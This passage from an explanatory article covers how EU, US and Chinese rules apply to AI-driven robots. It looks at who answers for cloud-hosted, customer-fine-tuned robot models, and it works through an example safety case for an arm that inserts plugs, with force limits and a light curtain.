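Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that this leaves workers without equivalent protection for two years. The concern is reasonable, but the move is only part of the cause, because the amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for other regulated products to the same date. The Machinery Regulation already contains some rules on autonomous machines, as the list above shows. Workers would have less protection if the Commission delivered its new requirements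 late or made them weaker than the AI Act's.

Makers also have few official standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the rules for other high-risk uses of AI, such as those the Act lists by purpose, start to apply on 2 December 2027. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. They had missed deadlines for the full set in April and August 2025.

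### The United States and China

In the United States, companies don't need federal approval before they sell an industrial robot. Employers have a general legal duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards, and injured people can sue. Voluntary standards supply much of the detail. ZDNet Korea reports that Franklin told the audience in Seoul that standards are not law, but that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. This system can adapt quickly, but a new home robot gets less scrutiny before sale than a factory robot whose buyer insists on a certificate.

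China is trying to build a set of national standards for humanoid robots while production grows. Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia "100 standard" da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) describes draft guidelines that were open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. They cover test methods, ways of grading what a robot can do, and safety management. A coordinated system is due by 2028. More than 100 standards for humanoids were already in preparation or under preliminary study in China and abroad.

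On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), it would set out the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators, among others, and give each robot a tamper-proof identifier. Both could help investigators after an accident. But most of the reported provisions concern privacy and emotional dependence, and the article mentions no limit on force. The ministry expects Chinese companies to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, which means many robots will be in use before these rules are finished.

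### Who vouches for a model that runs in the cloud?

These rules work best when one company designs a machine and sells it as a finished product. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (13 October 2026), Physical Intelligence opened a trial service, the Pi API, with a different arrangement. Customers upload their own demonstrations, fine-tune a model on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, and run it over the internet on their own robots.

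Some early uses involve substantial force. Almond, a San Francisco robot maker, worked with the service for four days to obtain a model that lets its own robot remove rough edges from parts. Physical Intelligence has also worked with Actor, whose driverless wheel loader scoops material into trucks at a commercial site in Utah.

When a customer fine-tunes Physical Intelligence's base model on its own demonstrations and runs it on another company's arm, each company knows only part of what matters for safety. Physical Intelligence knows how it trained the base model, the customer knows the task and the demonstrations, and the arm's maker knows how the controller responds to a wrong command. A test of the base model doesn't cover what the customer's data changed, and a test of the arm covers neither the base model nor those changes.

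Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer is whoever makes a machine and sells it under its own name, or makes it for its own use. A factory that builds a robot cell around a purchased arm and a rented model would probably count as the cell's manufacturer. It would have to vouch for the safety of the whole cell, although it can't inspect how the base model was trained. A company that supplies only the model would probably not count as a manufacturer, unless it sold the model as a safety component.

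Model updates make it harder to divide responsibility. Physical Intelligence says it can rapidly update the models behind its service. A change the manufacturer didn't plan counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain new protective measures. An update that makes a robot press 20 percent harder might not qualify if the existing force limit still holds. If the manufacturer did plan for updates, its original risk assessment should have covered them. So the factory needs to know which version is running and needs time to test a new version before the robot uses it.

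According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, when another company becomes responsible for a high-risk system, for instance by substantially modifying it, the AI Act requires the original provider to share technical documents and known failure modes, and to give access for testing. But the European Union's amendment does not include this rule among the articles it tells the Commission to carry over into machinery law. Unless the Commission adds it, a factory may have to negotiate for this information in its contract.

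Running the model remotely also creates a physical problem. Physical Intelligence reports that some early users had trouble with their network connections. If the connection drops while an arm is pressing on a plug, the arm may finish its last action chunk and then hold its position, still pressing. The safe response has to come from the robot's onboard controller, which should be able to reduce the force, support any load and stop without the cloud.

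### A safety case for one kind of plug

When no single test is enough to show that a system is safe, engineers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use might be a VLA-controlled arm pushing one type of plug into sockets on a factory test bench while a worker places appliances on the bench.

Inserting the plug takes 30 N, which is far below the 140 N guideline for a trapped hand but above the limit of about 13 N for a single pin. The pin's limit is lower because the permitted force falls with the contact area, and the tip of each flat pin measures only about 0.09 cm². A force limit low enough to protect a hand from the pins would be too low for the robot to insert the plug, so the factory has to keep hands away from the plug while it moves.

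It could do this with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when a hand crosses them. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and back off, and a hand moves at 2 m/s, the beams must be at least 60 cm from anywhere the plug can reach. The factory also limits the pushing force to 40 N to protect the socket and the robot. The safety case might then contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | When to repeat the work |
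|---|---|---|
| The robot does only this job | Fixed list of plugs, sockets and instructions; locked settings | New plug, socket or instruction |
| No hand can reach the moving plug | Light curtain at performance level d; measured stopping time and distance | New layout, speed or load |
| The arm never pushes with more than 40 N | Worst-case commands sent straight to the controller; force measured on hard and soft targets | New arm, tool or controller |
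| A stop releases anything trapped | Dummy hand with force sensors; time until the force is gone | New tool or stopping method |
| Faults leave the robot in a safe state | Deliberate loss of network, power and each sensor | New hardware or control software |
| Every plug is fully seated | Electrical resistance check on each connection | New connector |
| The model seldom reaches the force limit | Force records from 300 or more attempts | Every model update |

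An assessor would look for gaps between the claims. Maintenance staff, for instance, may need to work inside the light curtain, so the safety case has to cover how they switch the robot off and keep it off. The 40 N limit and the stop may also share a sensor or a processor, in which case one fault could disable both and the assessor can't treat them as independent.

Only the last claim depends mainly on the VLA. If the supplier changes the model, the factory can repeat 300 attempts in five hours, at one a minute. If the force never reaches the limit, the factory has shown that the new version reaches it in less than about 1 percent of attempts. This evidence would be far too weak if a person's safety depended on it alone, but the light curtain and the force limit protect people, and their tests still apply after the change. The 300 attempts mainly show that the robot will work without constant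 interruptions.

The factory should also keep the force records from normal operation. At 1,000 plugs a day, it would have 100,000 attempts after 100 days, enough to detect a slow rise in force as the gripper wears, or a problem that appears once in 10,000 attempts. If the factory later wants the robot to plug in whatever appliance a customer sends, the first claim would no longer be true, and the factory would have to reassess the pins, forces and sockets for each new type of appliance.
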